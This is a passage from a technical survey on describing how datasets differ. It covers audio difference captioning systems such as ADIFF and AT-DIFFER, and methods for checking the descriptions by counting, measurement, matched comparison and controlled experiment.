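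They aimed to improve ordinary captions of single recordings. On Clotho, a collection of recordings with five human captions each, the SPIDEr score rose 7%, from 0.272 to 0.291. The paper illustrates difference captions only with examples, which vary in accuracy. When the researchers subtracted the sound of children from a mixture, which should have left a horn, the system described an engine getting louder. When they added laughter, it described a person speaking and then a child laughing, which is much closer.

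### How ADIFF turns two recordings into an explanation

The descriptions in AudioDiffCaps are short edits to nearly identical recordings. Deshmukh, Han and colleagues (2025), in *ADIFF*, wanted fuller explanations of how any two recordings differ. Their system works in five steps:

1. An audio encoder named HTSAT, already trained to recognise 527 kinds of sound, converts ten seconds of each recording into an embedding.
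2. A projection layer expands each embedding into 40 vectors of the kind that GPT-2, a small language model, uses for tokens. GPT-2 can then process a recording as if it were 40 tokens of text.
3. The system puts a separator between the two recordings and adds another 40 vectors for the user's request, for a total of 40 + 1 + 40 + 40 = 121.
4. A further network, the cross-projection layer, lets all 121 vectors influence one another.
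5. GPT-2 continues from the result and writes the explanation.

The researchers added the separator and the cross-projection layer because a basic version without them confused recordings that contained similar sounds. To see what the layer did, they matched its output vectors to the nearest words in GPT-2's vocabulary. For recordings of an explosion and a helicopter, the vectors for the first matched "explosion" and "crack", and those for the second matched "helicop" and "loud". The vectors for the user's request matched "frequency", "pitch" and "range". The layer therefore seems to store the properties it is comparing in the request's vectors, although matching vectors to words gives only an approximate reading of them.

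Training has three stages. The first is already complete, since the audio encoder comes trained on sounds and GPT-2 on text. In the second, the researchers freeze both models and train only the layers that connect them, because large early corrections could damage what the models have already learned. In the third, they also fine-tune GPT-2, slowly and for at most ten passes through the data. The training data also includes requests to caption only the first or only the second recording, which teaches the system to distinguish the two.

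### Reference explanations written from captions

ADIFF can write explanations at three levels of detail. A concise one names the main sounds in about 28 words. A brief one takes about 52 words and adds the order of the sounds and the likely scene. A detailed one takes about 155 words and adds qualities such as pitch and loudness, and how the recording might make a listener feel.

A language model wrote these explanations. The researchers took pairs of recordings from Clotho and AudioCaps, a larger collection of ten-second clips, and gave the model one human-written caption for each recording. They told it to explain the difference using its knowledge of sound sources, materials, acoustics and emotions. People then checked the explanations in the test set, removing invented sounds and adding missing details. The researchers could not afford to check the training set, which has about 68,000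 explanations at each level.

The language model had no access to the recordings, so it could only guess at qualities the captions left out. If a caption mentions a dog barking, the model can write that the barks are sharp and loud, because barks usually are, but it can't detect that this particular dog is far away. Wijngaard, Formisano and colleagues (2024) note in *Audio-Language Datasets of Scenes and Events* that annotators concentrate on the most noticeable sounds and often omit the background.

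ADIFF's own explanations have the same weakness. They give the frequency of someone cutting wood as likely 2–5 kHz and that of footsteps in snow as 100–200 Hz. These figures might be right, but ADIFF learned to produce them from references that weren't based on measurements. Another explanation describes a helicopter as having a consistent pitch and amplitude, then describes sudden changes in loudness in the same recording.

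### Results by level and dataset

The table shows SPIDEr scores for ADIFF as the researchers added each part, and for Qwen-Audio, a larger model that accepts two recordings. They fine-tuned Qwen-Audio on the same data, once with a small adapter and once in full. In the first row, the audio encoder has random weights, so the system can learn how explanations are usually worded but gets almost no information from the sound.

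| System | AudioCaps, concise | AudioCaps, brief | AudioCaps, detailed | Clotho, concise | Clotho, brief | Clotho, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audio encoder | 0.128 | 0.154 | 0.107 | 0.127 | 0.589 | 0.127 |
| Basic version | 0.220 | 0.225 | 0.123 | 0.212 | 0.641 | 0.166 |
| + separator and cross-projection | 0.287 | 0.243 | 0.154 | 0.195 | 0.904 | 0.196 |
| + captions of either recording | 0.300 | 0.296 | 0.150 | 0.511 | 0.689 | 0.124 |
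| + fine-tuned GPT-2 (full ADIFF) | 0.303 | 0.345 | 0.183 | 0.652 | 0.692 | 0.417 |
| Qwen-Audio, adapter | 0.235 | 0.212 | 0.173 | 0.230 | 0.756 | 0.182 |
| Qwen-Audio, fully fine-tuned | 0.258 | 0.241 | 0.082 | 0.204 | 0.958 | 0.172 |

ADIFF scored best in five of the six columns, even though Qwen-Audio's language model is about 55 times larger. The exception is the brief level on Clotho, where the fully fine-tuned Qwen-Audio scored 0.958 and ADIFF 0.692.

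That column is a poor test of how well a system uses the audio, because a system with a random audio encoder still scored 0.589. An unfinished version of ADIFF scored 0.904 there, well above the final version. Qwen-Audio's lead over ADIFF also comes almost entirely from CIDEr (1.620 against 1.124), while the SPICE scores are close (0.301 against 0.260). Deshmukh and colleagues say brief explanations are the easiest to imitate, since about 15% of their words only set up the contrast. This can't be the whole explanation, because the random encoder scored just 0.154 at the same level on AudioCaps.

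Fine-tuning GPT-2 in the last stage improved all six scores and more than tripled the score for detailed explanations on Clotho. The separator and cross-projection layer improved five of the six. Training on captions of either recording helped at two levels on AudioCaps and had mixed effects on Clotho. Among versions of GPT-2 with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the two largest did worse than the smallest with the same amount of computing, although they were still improving when the others had levelled off.

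Adding about 366,000 more training pairs per level from a third collection generally lowered the scores, but ADIFF then used a richer vocabulary and covered more kinds of sound. A better explanation can get a lower SPIDEr score because its wording differs from the references.

#### What listeners thought

Five professionals listened to pairs of recordings on headphones and rated the explanations from 1 to 5. The pairs came from three sources: similar sounds recorded in a studio (such as different breeds of dog), everyday sounds, and music. These are the average ratings:

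| System | Correctness | Detail | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio, not fine-tuned | 2.81 | 2.56 | 3.23 |
| Basic version of ADIFF | 3.26 | 3.35 | 3.39 |
| Qwen-Audio, adapter | 3.24 | 3.48 | 3.44 |
| Qwen-Audio, fully fine-tuned | 3.28 | 3.45 | 3.49 |
| ADIFF | 3.47 | 3.53 | 3.57 |

Fine-tuning made a bigger difference than the choice between ADIFF and Qwen-Audio. It raised Qwen-Audio's correctness score by 0.47, and ADIFF scored another 0.19 higher. A correctness score of 3 means an explanation mixes accurate and inaccurate details. On the studio recordings, where the sounds were most alike, ADIFF averaged only 3.12 and the fully fine-tuned Qwen-Audio 3.09.

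These results show that fine-tuning helped a model from 2023, but not whether the strongest models of 2026 need it for the same task.

### The cost of training on differences

Fine-tuning a model to describe differences can make it worse at describing single recordings. Jia, Zhang and Qin (2025), in *From Contrast to Commonality*, trained copies of Qwen2-Audio, a successor to Qwen-Audio, on recordings before and after an edit. One copy learned to state the difference, as in "add a burst of bird song", another to describe what the two recordings had in common, and a third to write ordinary captions.

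The researchers then asked all three copies for ordinary captions of Clotho recordings. The copy trained on ordinary captions had a SPIDEr score of 0.283, and the one trained on shared content matched it. The copy trained on differences scored 0.075. Part of the drop is probably due to style, since that copy had learned to write short instructions. But its score also fell on FENSE, which depends more on meaning, from 0.59 to 0.39.

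This is less serious for someone who only wants difference descriptions. The researchers trained a small adapter and left the original weights unchanged, so a user can remove the adapter to get the ordinary captioner back. The problem does matter for a system that needs one model to both caption recordings and describe their differences.

### Mismatches between a recording and a text

A related task is to compare a recording with a text that is supposed to describe it. This is useful for checking captions and whether a generated sound matches its prompt. Fujii, Okamoto and colleagues built a large dataset for this task in *AT-DIFFER* (October 2026).

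The dataset is built from recordings of single sounds, which are used alone, played two at once, or played one after the other. Each recording has a text, usually with a deliberate mistake. The text might name the wrong sound, leave one out, add one, reverse the order, or confuse overlapping sounds with consecutive ones. The correct answers come from templates, such as "The caption leaves out the sound of thunder that is actually present." There are 149,172 examples for training and 33,642 for testing.

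The researchers tested Qwen3-Omni, an open model that accepts audio, before and after fine-tuning. It had to decide whether there was a mismatch, identify the type, and describe it:

| Training | Mismatch detected correctly | Type identified correctly | SPIDEr of description |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 58.5% | 0.735 |
| On descriptions only | 75.4% | 20.2% | 1.664 |
| On all three answers | 94.8% | 91.7% | 3.845 |

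Training on the descriptions alone made the model worse at the other two tasks. The model also wrote worse descriptions than one trained on all three answers, so learning the intermediate steps seems to have helped.

The SPIDEr scores are much higher than ADIFF's because every correct answer follows a template, and scores can't be compared across the two datasets. To measure how much a model could gain by learning the templates, the researchers randomly changed parts of the correct answers. Answers with the right type of mismatch but random sounds scored 0.634, and answers with the right sounds but a random type scored 2.659. The fully trained model scored higher than both, so it had learned more than the templates.

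The rise in type identification from 58.5% to 91.7% is probably the best evidence for fine-tuning, because it depends less on wording. Still, the test doesn't show how well prompting could work at its best, because the researchers turned off Qwen3-Omni's usual reasoning to keep its answers short and easy to process. The recordings were also artificial, with no more than two sounds each, and the mistakes never involved how long a sound lasted or how many times it occurred.

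### Pitch, pace and loudness

The obvious way to avoid fine-tuning would be to use the image pipeline, captioning samples and then comparing the captions. The evidence initially looks encouraging. On MMAU, a set of questions about speech, music and other sounds, GPT-4o answered 58.7% correctly using only captions of the recordings, while Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 53.0% correctly using the recordings themselves. *Mellow* (Deshmukh, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) includes both results in a comparison with its own small audio model, which was trained partly on data from ADIFF's pairs.

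But a model can answer many such questions without using the sound. When the researchers replaced the recordings with noise, Mellow's performance fell by only about 13%.

Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, measured this problem in November 2026 with 19 open models and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked the same questions about a recording, about a written transcript of it, and about a synthetic voice reading the transcript. They defined two gains:

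- accuracy with the recording minus accuracy with the synthetic voice
- accuracy with both transcript and recording minus accuracy with the transcript alone.

Both of Gemini's gains were close to zero on questions about what someone said. The gains were 27.7 and 23.8 percentage points on questions about the recording as a whole, such as who is speaking or with what emotion, and 26.4 and 22.6 points on questions about stress, intonation or which part is higher in pitch. A system that compared only transcripts would miss these differences in how the recordings sound.

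The open models made much less use of the sound. On the questions about stress, intonation and pitch, their average gains were 3.1 and 2.7 points, and their accuracy with the recording was 33.5%, compared with 75.4% for Gemini.

Information about pitch does reach at least some of these models. When two sentences by the same speaker were joined together, a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of one open model, Gemma-4 12B, identified the higher-pitched sentence 97.9% of the time. When asked directly, the model was right 49.4% of the time, no better than chance.

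Unlike a transcript, a good caption might mention that a woman is speaking quickly. But if a model can't identify the higher of two voices when asked, its captions are unlikely to be reliable about pitch. A pipeline that relies on those captions would probably miss a difference in pitch between two sets of recordings, even if the captioner's internal activity contained it. With a stronger captioner such as Gemini, the quality of the comparison would depend heavily on whether the prompt explicitly asked for pitch, pace and loudness, and the captions would still contain errors if it did.

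A model given both recordings can still compare them poorly. Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Judge*, asked GPT-4o-Audio which of two recordings had faster speech. It was right 46.9% of the time, while people were right 77.8% of the time. Joining the two recordings into one file raised the model's accuracy to 54.2%, and adding four solved examples raised it to 63.7%. Current models may do better, which is easy to check before relying on one.

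Fine-tuning helped much more in Peng and colleagues' experiments. They trained adapters for two open models on roughly 104,000 questions about sound. Accuracy on questions about stress, intonation and pitch rose from 35.4% to 66.2% for Gemma and from 34.0% to 78.4% for Qwen2.5-Omni, slightly above Gemini. They also included 16,000 other questions on which the training penalised departing from the original model's answers. Accuracy on questions about what someone said stayed within a percentage point of where it started when these were included, but fell by 10.5 points for Gemma and 5.6 for Qwen when they were left out. The same precaution might prevent some of the damage that Jia and colleagues found.

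Another option is to measure the sound with ordinary signal-processing software and give the numbers to a language model as text. *CoLMbo-SV* (Baali, Bisht and colleagues, 2026) does this for pairs of voices. The system takes 18 measurements of each recording, including average pitch and syllable rate, then writes a report comparing the voices and decides whether they belong to the same person.

The training reports are better supported than ADIFF's references, because a language model wrote them from the measurements and a program rejected any report in which more than 20% of the numbers were wrong. In the finished system's reports, only 82% of the numerical claims matched the measurements, even though the system had the correct values in its input. The reports also mentioned the properties that had influenced the system's decision little more often than other properties, so they are better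 as comparisons of two voices than as explanations of the decision.

### From two recordings to two sets

As of December 2026, no published system seems to describe how two sets of sound or speech recordings differ. The same may be true of music, though this is less certain. New benchmarks still compare one recording with another. In *MRMAD* (2026), for example, a model receives two recordings and has to identify the most noticeable fault in the second compared with the first.

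The image pipeline could probably carry over, because the necessary parts exist. Nobody appears to have tested the following procedure:

1. Draw 20 recordings from each set.
2. Have an audio model caption each one, with explicit questions about pitch, pace, loudness and background noise. In *LAION-Audio-XL* (2026), the open model MOSS-Audio-8B ranked first among seven captioning systems with both human listeners and LLM judges.
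3. Add direct measurements of pitch, pace and loudness to the captions.
4. Have a strong language model read the captions and propose differences that answer the user's question.
5. Score each proposal on every recording in both sets with an audio-text similarity model, which does for sounds what CLIP does for images. *LAION-Audio-XL* includes a family of these, trained with the same kind of objective as CLIP.
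6. Rank the proposals by AUC and test the best ones on held-out recordings.

The scoring step is the least certain. Similarity models learn from captions, so they may miss anything captions rarely mention. The tests on chest X-rays showed that a good captioner isn't enough if the verifier can't detect the difference. For pitch, pace and loudness, comparing the measurements directly would be safer than using a similarity model.

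Using more recordings can make up for an unreliable verifier, but only if the verifier does better than chance. Suppose 40% of the recordings in set A and 25% of those in set B contain fast speech. A verifier that is right 60% of the time about both fast and slow speech would label 48% of A and 45% of B as fast. The measured validity would be 0.03 instead of 0.15. To reach a p-value of 0.001, a user would need about 5,300 recordings in each set, compared with about 180 with a perfect verifier. A verifier that was right only half the time would label 50% of both sets as fast, so adding recordings would not reveal the difference.

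Recording conditions could also produce true but useless answers. If two call centres use different telephones, "has a background hiss" might separate their calls better than anything the staff do. The user could exclude such answers in the question given to the proposer, as Zhong and colleagues did for texts, or compare only calls made with the same equipment.

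## Confirming a description by a separate measurement

Software that measures pitch can confirm a description of a pitch difference independently of the system that wrote the description. A test on held-out data usually isn't independent, because it relies on the same verifier. If the verifier labels polite refusals as apologies, it will do the same on new samples, and a false claim that one model apologizes more will pass again.

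The best evidence that a difference exists is usually a record of how someone collected the data. A direct count is next best, followed by a measurement of something closely related to the description. None of these shows whether the difference affects anything, such as how often a classifier makes mistakes. Showing that requires comparing matched groups or, better still, running an experiment that changes only one thing.

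### Going back to the source

SUBJ is a dataset of 10,000 short texts, half labelled subjective and half objective. When Zhong and colleagues ran their 2022 system on it, the system produced the description "is a plot summary of a film" for the objective texts and "is a quote from a film review" for the subjective ones. Readers can check both descriptions against the paper that introduced the dataset.

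*A Sentimental Education* (Pang and Lee, 2004) took 5,000 snippets of film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and 5,000 sentences from plot summaries on the Internet Movie Database. It called the plot sentences only "mostly" objective, so the system's descriptions were more accurate than the dataset's labels.

The labels suited their original purpose, which was to help Pang and Lee judge whether a film review was positive or negative. Sentences about the plot could mislead that judgement. For example, "The protagonist tries to protect her good name" contains the word "good" but no opinion of the film. Removing the sentences that a classifier labelled objective raised the accuracy of one simple method from 82.8% to 86.4%. Later researchers, including Zhong in an earlier paper, used the dataset as a general test of subjectivity. But a model could do well on it by recognising the style of film reviews,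 and then fail on political speeches or customer complaints.

A source document is strong evidence because it covers every sample, so nobody has to judge the texts one by one. Several of the system's other descriptions match the origins of their datasets. For SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, it produced "describes a picture", and for a dataset built from questions on the website Quora, it produced "contains a question". The researchers already knew where these texts came from, so the matches are evidence that the system works but add no new information about the data.

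Earlier research can also confirm a description. MNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence may follow from the first or contradict it. According to the system's description, the contradictions more often contain "a negative statement", a pattern Gururangan and colleagues had already found in 2018.

### Counting with a program

Many descriptions name something that a short program can find. After both of their methods reported that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version, Kempf and colleagues searched the answers for table formatting. It appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. The share of answers with equations written in LaTeX, a notation for mathematics, rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. Only the autoencoder method had explicitly reported the change in equations, though the prompting method had described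 the stable version's formatting as plainer.

A count can also test the LLM judge. For the description about tables, the judge's verdicts give a net difference of about 10.6 percentage points, and the count gives 13.2. These are close enough to suggest that the judge can recognise a table, but they are much weaker evidence that it can recognise overconfident advice, which no simple program can count.

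The same researchers confirmed that the Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave shorter answers. Its answers averaged 68.1 tokens, compared with 495.8 for the original model. The real gap may be larger, because the researchers cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens. The judge had already found the fine-tuned model's answer shorter on about 78% of the test prompts, so the difference in averages is not only due to a few very long answers.

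When a program can do the checking, it should usually replace the verifier. Zhong and colleagues admit that their verifier could not detect a hyperlink as reliably as a simple rule could. Programs also make mistakes, such as counting computer code as a table because both contain vertical bars. Reading a few of the answers the program counted and a few it didn't is a quick way to find such errors.

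### Measuring with another instrument

According to VisDiff, version 2 of Stable Diffusion produces more "vibrant and contrasting colors" than version 1. To check this, Dunlap and colleagues computed the images' average saturation, a rough measure of vibrancy that is higher when colours are further from grey. On the prompts that had produced the description, average saturation was 112.61 for version 2 and 110.45 for version 1. On a separate collection of prompts, it was 97.96 for version 2 and 93.49 for version 1.

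This is good evidence that version 2 uses stronger colours, because the result held on new prompts and the measurement involved neither captions nor CLIP. The size of the difference is less clear, since the gap in saturation was about 2% on the first collection and 5% on the second. CLIP's AUC for "vibrant colors" fell slightly between the two, from 0.72 to 0.70, so CLIP must be responding to something besides average saturation, perhaps contrast. The averages also don't show how often an image from version 2 is the more colourful one.

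VisDiff also found that version 2 produces more "images with frames or borders" than version 1, which nobody had reported before. To check this, the researchers used an edge detector to look for straight white lines 5 to 20 pixels thick and more than 300 pixels long, in images 512 pixels wide. On the second collection of prompts, it found them in 13.6% of version 2's images and 5.4% of version 1's.

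The difference in white lines is real but explains only part of CLIP's result. A yes/no predicate that is true of 13.6% of one set and 5.4% of the other has an AUC of about 0.54, while CLIP's AUC for the related description "artworks placed on stands or in frames" was 0.66 on the same collection. Its scores probably also reflected coloured frames, stands or anything that looked like a work of art, which the edge detector would not count.

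New prompts can't rule out a cause that both collections share. The researchers gave both versions a list of things to avoid, which included "cropped" and "out of frame". This list may have led version 2 to draw a frame around the picture. Repeating the measurement without the list would show whether version 2 generally draws borders.

Another of the paper's checks used new images but relied on CLIP, the same model that had ranked the descriptions. VisDiff produced 25 descriptions of photos that people remember easily, such as "close-up of individual people", and 25 of photos they forget, such as "sunsets and sunrises". CLIP then matched each photo in a test set to the closest of the 50 descriptions, which correctly predicted whether the photo was memorable 89.8% of the time. The memory scores came from people, so the descriptions as a group clearly contain useful information. But if CLIP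 matches "humorous elements" to the wrong photos, for instance, it could have made the same mistake in both the ranking and the test.

### Comparing matched groups

VisDiff can look for a classifier's weaknesses by comparing the images it gets wrong with those it gets right. For the images that two versions of the classifier ResNet both got wrong, the top descriptions were "humanized object items" and "people interacting with objects". This suggests that ResNet does worse on pictures with people in them.

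To test this, Dunlap and colleagues used an object detector to find the ImageNet photos that contain people. They used only categories where roughly half the photos had people. Without this restriction, ResNet could score lower on photos with people even if the people made no difference. This would happen if, for example, most of the people were in photos of musical instruments, and instruments were hard to tell apart.

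| Classifier | Accuracy with people | Accuracy without people | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.24% | 69.96% | 2.72 |
| ResNet-101 | 68.75% | 72.30% | 3.55 |
| Both combined | 74.86% | 77.32% | 2.46 |

The paper's text gives the drop as 3–4%, but its figures show gaps of about 2.5 to 3.6 points. The paper doesn't give the number of photos, which matters for gaps this small. With 1,000 photos in each group, the standard error of ResNet-50's gap would be about 2.1 points, so chance could easily explain the gap. With 10,000 in each group, the standard error would be about 0.7 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

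Even if the gap is real, the people themselves may not cause ResNet's errors. ImageNet has categories for suits, jerseys and sunglasses, but its standard scoring accepts only one label per photo. If a cyclist is wearing sunglasses and the label is "mountain bike", the answer "sunglasses" counts as wrong. Photos with people may contain more things that ResNet could correctly name. Editing the people out of the photos and running ResNet again would be a more direct test.

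### Changing one thing

Zhong and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on text. Their system had compared spam with ordinary messages in a popular collection of text messages and produced the description that the spam "has a higher number of hyperlinks". To test whether a classifier trained on the collection would rely on links, they fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, which reached 99% accuracy on messages from the same source. They then gave it ten messages with links about their own research. It classified all ten as spam, but none of them after the researchers removed the links.

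This is stronger evidence than the ResNet comparison because each message is compared with itself, so the topic, tone and sender stay the same. If links made no difference, any changes in the classifier's labels would be equally likely to go either way, and all ten would change from spam to not spam only about once in 1,000 attempts.

Ten messages are still a very small sample, so the classifier could plausibly flag as few as 70% of such messages because of their links. The paper's introduction says that models trained on this collection "always" treat links as spam, but one model and ten similar messages cannot show that.

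The experiment also tested a different claim from the original description. It measured how the classifier responds to links, not whether spam contains more of them, which a program could check by counting. Neither measurement can show whether relying on links is a fault. The researchers leave that decision to the classifier's users, since a link might be a sensible warning sign in some settings.

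### An untested cause

ImageNetV2 is a newer test set for models trained on ImageNet. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built it by following the original procedure as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019), but models are 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it. When Dunlap and colleagues compared the two sets of images using VisDiff, its top description of ImageNetV2 was "photos taken from Instagram".

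Taken literally, this is wrong or at least misleading, because the images came from the photo site Flickr. The researchers took it to mean that the new photos are more recent and look more like social media. There is good evidence that they are more recent. Flickr's records date 72% of them to between 2012 and 2013 and the other 28% to between 2013 and 2014, while the original photos are older. The new set also includes photos of gymnastics at the 2012 Olympics and of handheld computers showing WhatsApp.

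The researchers then conjectured that the popularity of Instagram-style photos might help explain the drop in accuracy. Instagram's growth from 50 million users in 2012 to 300 million in 2014 makes this plausible, but they didn't test it. VisDiff also found that CLIP has an advantage over ResNet on the new photos that show people interacting with objects. This fits the conjecture but isn't independent support, because it comes from the same system.

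Other researchers have tested two different explanations. The first concerns how the new set's photos were chosen. Paid workers judged whether each photo matched its label, and the set's creators then selected photos so that the share of workers who said yes was about the same as for the original set. But each share came from only about ten workers, so some photos scored too high by luck.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains the problem with coins. If you flip ordinary coins ten times each and keep only those that land heads every time, they will seem to match trick coins that always land heads. But if you flip the kept coins again, only about half will land heads. In the same way, the new photos looked as easy to recognise as the originals, but many had scored that well by chance.

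The researchers asked 40 workers about each photo. The average share who said yes was 85.2% for the original photos and 80.7% for the new ones. The earlier figures were 71% and 73%, which put the new photos slightly ahead. After the researchers corrected for this bias, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

The second explanation is that many photos have more than one correct label. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) changed the scoring to allow for this. If a photo had three valid labels, for example, they compared those labels with the model's top three guesses. Across 315 models, this substantially reduced the gap between the two test sets.

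These results weaken the Instagram explanation but don't rule it out. A photo of friends posing around a dining table may be a less obvious picture of a table and may contain more things to name. Social media style could therefore be one reason the new photos are harder to recognise or have more valid labels. A direct test would compare accuracy on photos that people judge to be Instagram-style with accuracy on other photos in the same categories. An even better test would apply that style to some of the original photos and see whether accuracy falls.

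### True differences that barely separate two cities

Truetsch and colleagues compared pictures of pedestrians in Singapore's Queenstown district and Boston's Seaport district. A company might want such a comparison before moving its self-driving cars from one city to the other. The top eight descriptions of the Singapore pictures included "people wearing work vests", "people in construction zones" and "people wearing t-shirts".

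The AUCs of these three descriptions were between 0.541 and 0.547, so guessing a pedestrian's city from them is barely better than chance.

Descriptions with a low AUC can still be true and useful. If 10% of the pedestrians in Singapore wore work vests and 2% of those in Boston did, a perfect yes/no verifier would give an AUC of 0.54. Vests would still be five times as common in Singapore, which could matter a great deal for a self-driving car trained on few images of road workers. A low AUC shows that the description doesn't distinguish most pedestrians by city. How sure we can be that the difference is real depends on the number of pictures and the verifier's accuracy.

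The researchers say they validated all eight descriptions, using the dataset's annotations and outside statistics. The annotations are much stronger evidence than the outside statistics because they describe the same pictures. For the T-shirts, the researchers cite average yearly temperatures of 27.8 °C in Singapore and 11.0 °C in Boston, but a yearly average doesn't show what people were wearing when the cars were filming. If the Boston footage came from July, T-shirts might be just as common there.

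Another problem is that the researchers looked for supporting statistics after they had read the descriptions, when it is easy to find a fact that fits. If the system had reported more umbrellas in Singapore, they could have cited its rainfall. A statistic tests a description only if someone chooses it in advance and says which result would count against the description.

The eight validated descriptions also provide less evidence than eight independent ones would. Five of them concern construction, and the researchers support at least two of those five by citing the evidence for the first. If that evidence were wrong, several descriptions would lose their support.

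### Choosing a check

1. Decide whether the description is about where the data came from, how often something occurs in it, or what effect that has on a model.
2. For a claim about origin, read the paper or records that explain how the data was collected.
3. For a claim about frequency, write a program to count the feature on new samples. If that is impossible, use a measurement that played no part in proposing or ranking the description.
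4. For a claim about a model's mistakes, compare samples that have the feature with similar ones that lack it. Then add or remove the feature and run the model again.
5. Before looking at the result, write down what would count against the description. Afterwards, report the size of the difference and the number of samples.
6. If no such check is possible, present the claim as a conjecture.

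## What a short description leaves out

A description can pass an independent check and still give the user very little information. A user who reads that group A "mentions family" more often than group B doesn't learn how much more often, what counted as a mention, why the groups differ, or how else they differ. Each of these gaps can be partly filled.

### The size of the difference

Suppose one predicate is true of 11% of group A and 1% of group B, while another is true of 55% of A and 45% of B. Both have a validity of 0.10, and "more often" describes both correctly. But the first is 11 times as common in A as in B, and the second only about 1.2 times as common. If we repeatedly draw a pair of texts, one from each group, until exactly one of the pair fits the predicate, that text will come from A about 92% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second.

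Judgments of how useful a description is can also ignore the size of the difference. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues rated a description's relevance separately from its validity, which measures that size. They point out that "discusses the economy", as a difference between news from 2008 and 2007, would matter far more with a validity of 0.99 than with one of 0.0000001.

The obvious remedy is to print the numbers. Jiang and colleagues put the difference in percentage points beside each description, such as +46.3 for politely offering further help. Printing both percentages is better, because a difference of 10 points could mean 11% against 1% or 55% against 45%.

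Babbar and colleagues did this for answers written by people and by the 2022 version of ChatGPT. They chose five properties in advance and had GPT-3.5 Turbo judge whether each answer had them:

| Property | People | ChatGPT | ChatGPT, rewritten informally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent structure | 59.4% | 99.2% | 69.9% |
| Formal language | 22.6% | 93.2% | 10.1% |
| Neutral tone | 77.5% | 99.6% | 68.9% |
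| Subjective opinion | 26.9% | 0.9% | 17.5% |
| Technical references | 35.0% | 35.2% | 18.3% |

The table also shows similarities, which a list of differences would omit. For example, people and ChatGPT used technical references equally often.

The last column shows why the size of a difference matters to anyone who acts on a description. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to make ChatGPT's answers less formal, to resemble the human ones. The rewritten answers ended up less formal than people's, and the share with technical references, which had matched before, fell by half. A simple classifier using the five properties identified the writer 85% of the time with the original answers and 45% with the rewritten ones. The researchers take this drop as a sign that the texts had become more similar, but they had trained the classifier on the original answers, so it could also have failed because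 the rewritten ones differed from people's in other ways.

### Words that readers interpret differently

Zhong and colleagues explained in 2022 why a description is less precise than a mathematical hypothesis. Everyone agrees on what the number 7 means, but people from different social backgrounds disagree about which sentences are offensive. A majority vote or an LLM judge produces a single figure for "is offensive" that hides this disagreement. Abstract descriptions, which prompting tends to produce, probably leave the most room for disagreement.

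One remedy is to have a language model make the wording more precise before anyone counts the examples that fit it. The 2023 paper suggests changing "mentions people" to "mentions one or more humans", which would settle whether "I woke up this morning" qualifies.

Small changes in a description's wording can greatly change the measured difference between two datasets. Xu and colleagues compared maths lessons in which teachers dealt well with students' mistakes with lessons in which they dealt with them badly. Two versions of their system produced descriptions about homework, which the researchers treated as the same finding. One described teachers assigning or mentioning homework at the end of a lesson or between activities, which was 0.3 percentage points more common in the better lessons. The other described teachers assigning or discussing homework or practice problems to do outside class,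 and the gap was 10.2 points.

Some predicates also need an expert to check them. For example, Zhong and colleagues say that it takes medical training to decide whether someone's account of taking a drug "mentions psychedelics, such as LSD and shrooms". Ordinary raters may also bring their own assumptions. If they associate women's activities with family, they may find family in women's texts that don't mention it, and so create the difference they are supposed to be checking. Hiding the writer's sex from them would help, though the text itself may reveal it.

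### One predicate at a time

Some differences exist only in how two properties combine. Suppose that, for each of two airlines, half the reviews mention the price and half are angry. Airline A's angry reviews are the ones that mention the price, while airline B's are the ones that don't. "Mentions the price" and "is angry" each have a validity of zero, but knowing both is always enough to tell which airline a review is about.

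In 2022, Zhong and colleagues proposed joining predicates with "and". In 2023, they suggested a small decision tree, in which the answer to one yes-or-no question determines the next. For the airlines, the first question would be whether a review mentions the price, and the next would be whether it is angry.

Rules that combine predicates require a much larger search. Sixty predicates make 1,770 pairs, so some pair is much more likely to fit by chance, and the significance threshold has to be much stricter. HypoBench's results also suggest that models are bad at finding such rules.

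A longer list of single predicates is easier to produce but often repeats itself. For the lessons, the ordinary autoencoder method selected ten features, and four of their descriptions were versions of "the teacher asks students to explain their reasoning". The regression had selected features that each helped with prediction, but the language model described several of them in nearly the same words. It therefore makes sense to check for repetition again after the descriptions are written, for example with the test by Movva and colleagues, which keeps a description only if it improves the prediction beyond what the others achieve.

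### Differences that nobody counts

Validity and accuracy are measured only on the descriptions a system produces, so they don't show what it missed. Researchers can count the differences it missed only when they planted the differences themselves. In real data, a system might miss a behaviour that none of the prompts triggered, an object too rare to appear in the sample, or a change in pitch that the captions left out.

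A rough check is to train one classifier on the full texts and another only on yes-or-no answers about whether each description fits each text. If the first is much better at telling the groups apart, the descriptions have left out something useful. The fine-tuned Llama model's 8.7-point lead in HypoBench is a gap of this kind. The gap doesn't show what is missing, and even when it is small, the descriptions can miss a rare but dangerous behaviour, because rare behaviours hardly affect average accuracy.

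### A true difference with a misleading cause

A description can be true, well measured and still misleading. In this invented example, parents mention family in 50% of their texts, and everyone else does so in 10%. Parents wrote 60% of the texts in group A and 30% of those in group B. The shares that mention family are

A: 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.34

B: 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.22.

A system would correctly report that texts in A mention family more often, with a validity of 0.12, and the difference would also appear in held-out texts. But parents in A mention family exactly as often as parents in B, and the same is true of non-parents. The whole difference arises because A has a larger share of parents. Parenthood is a confounder here, a background factor that produces a difference between groups that a reader might attribute to something else.

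Whether this matters depends on the question. A magazine choosing articles for group A can use the 34% and 22% as they are, but those figures would mislead a psychologist asking whether the people in A care more about family than similar people in B.

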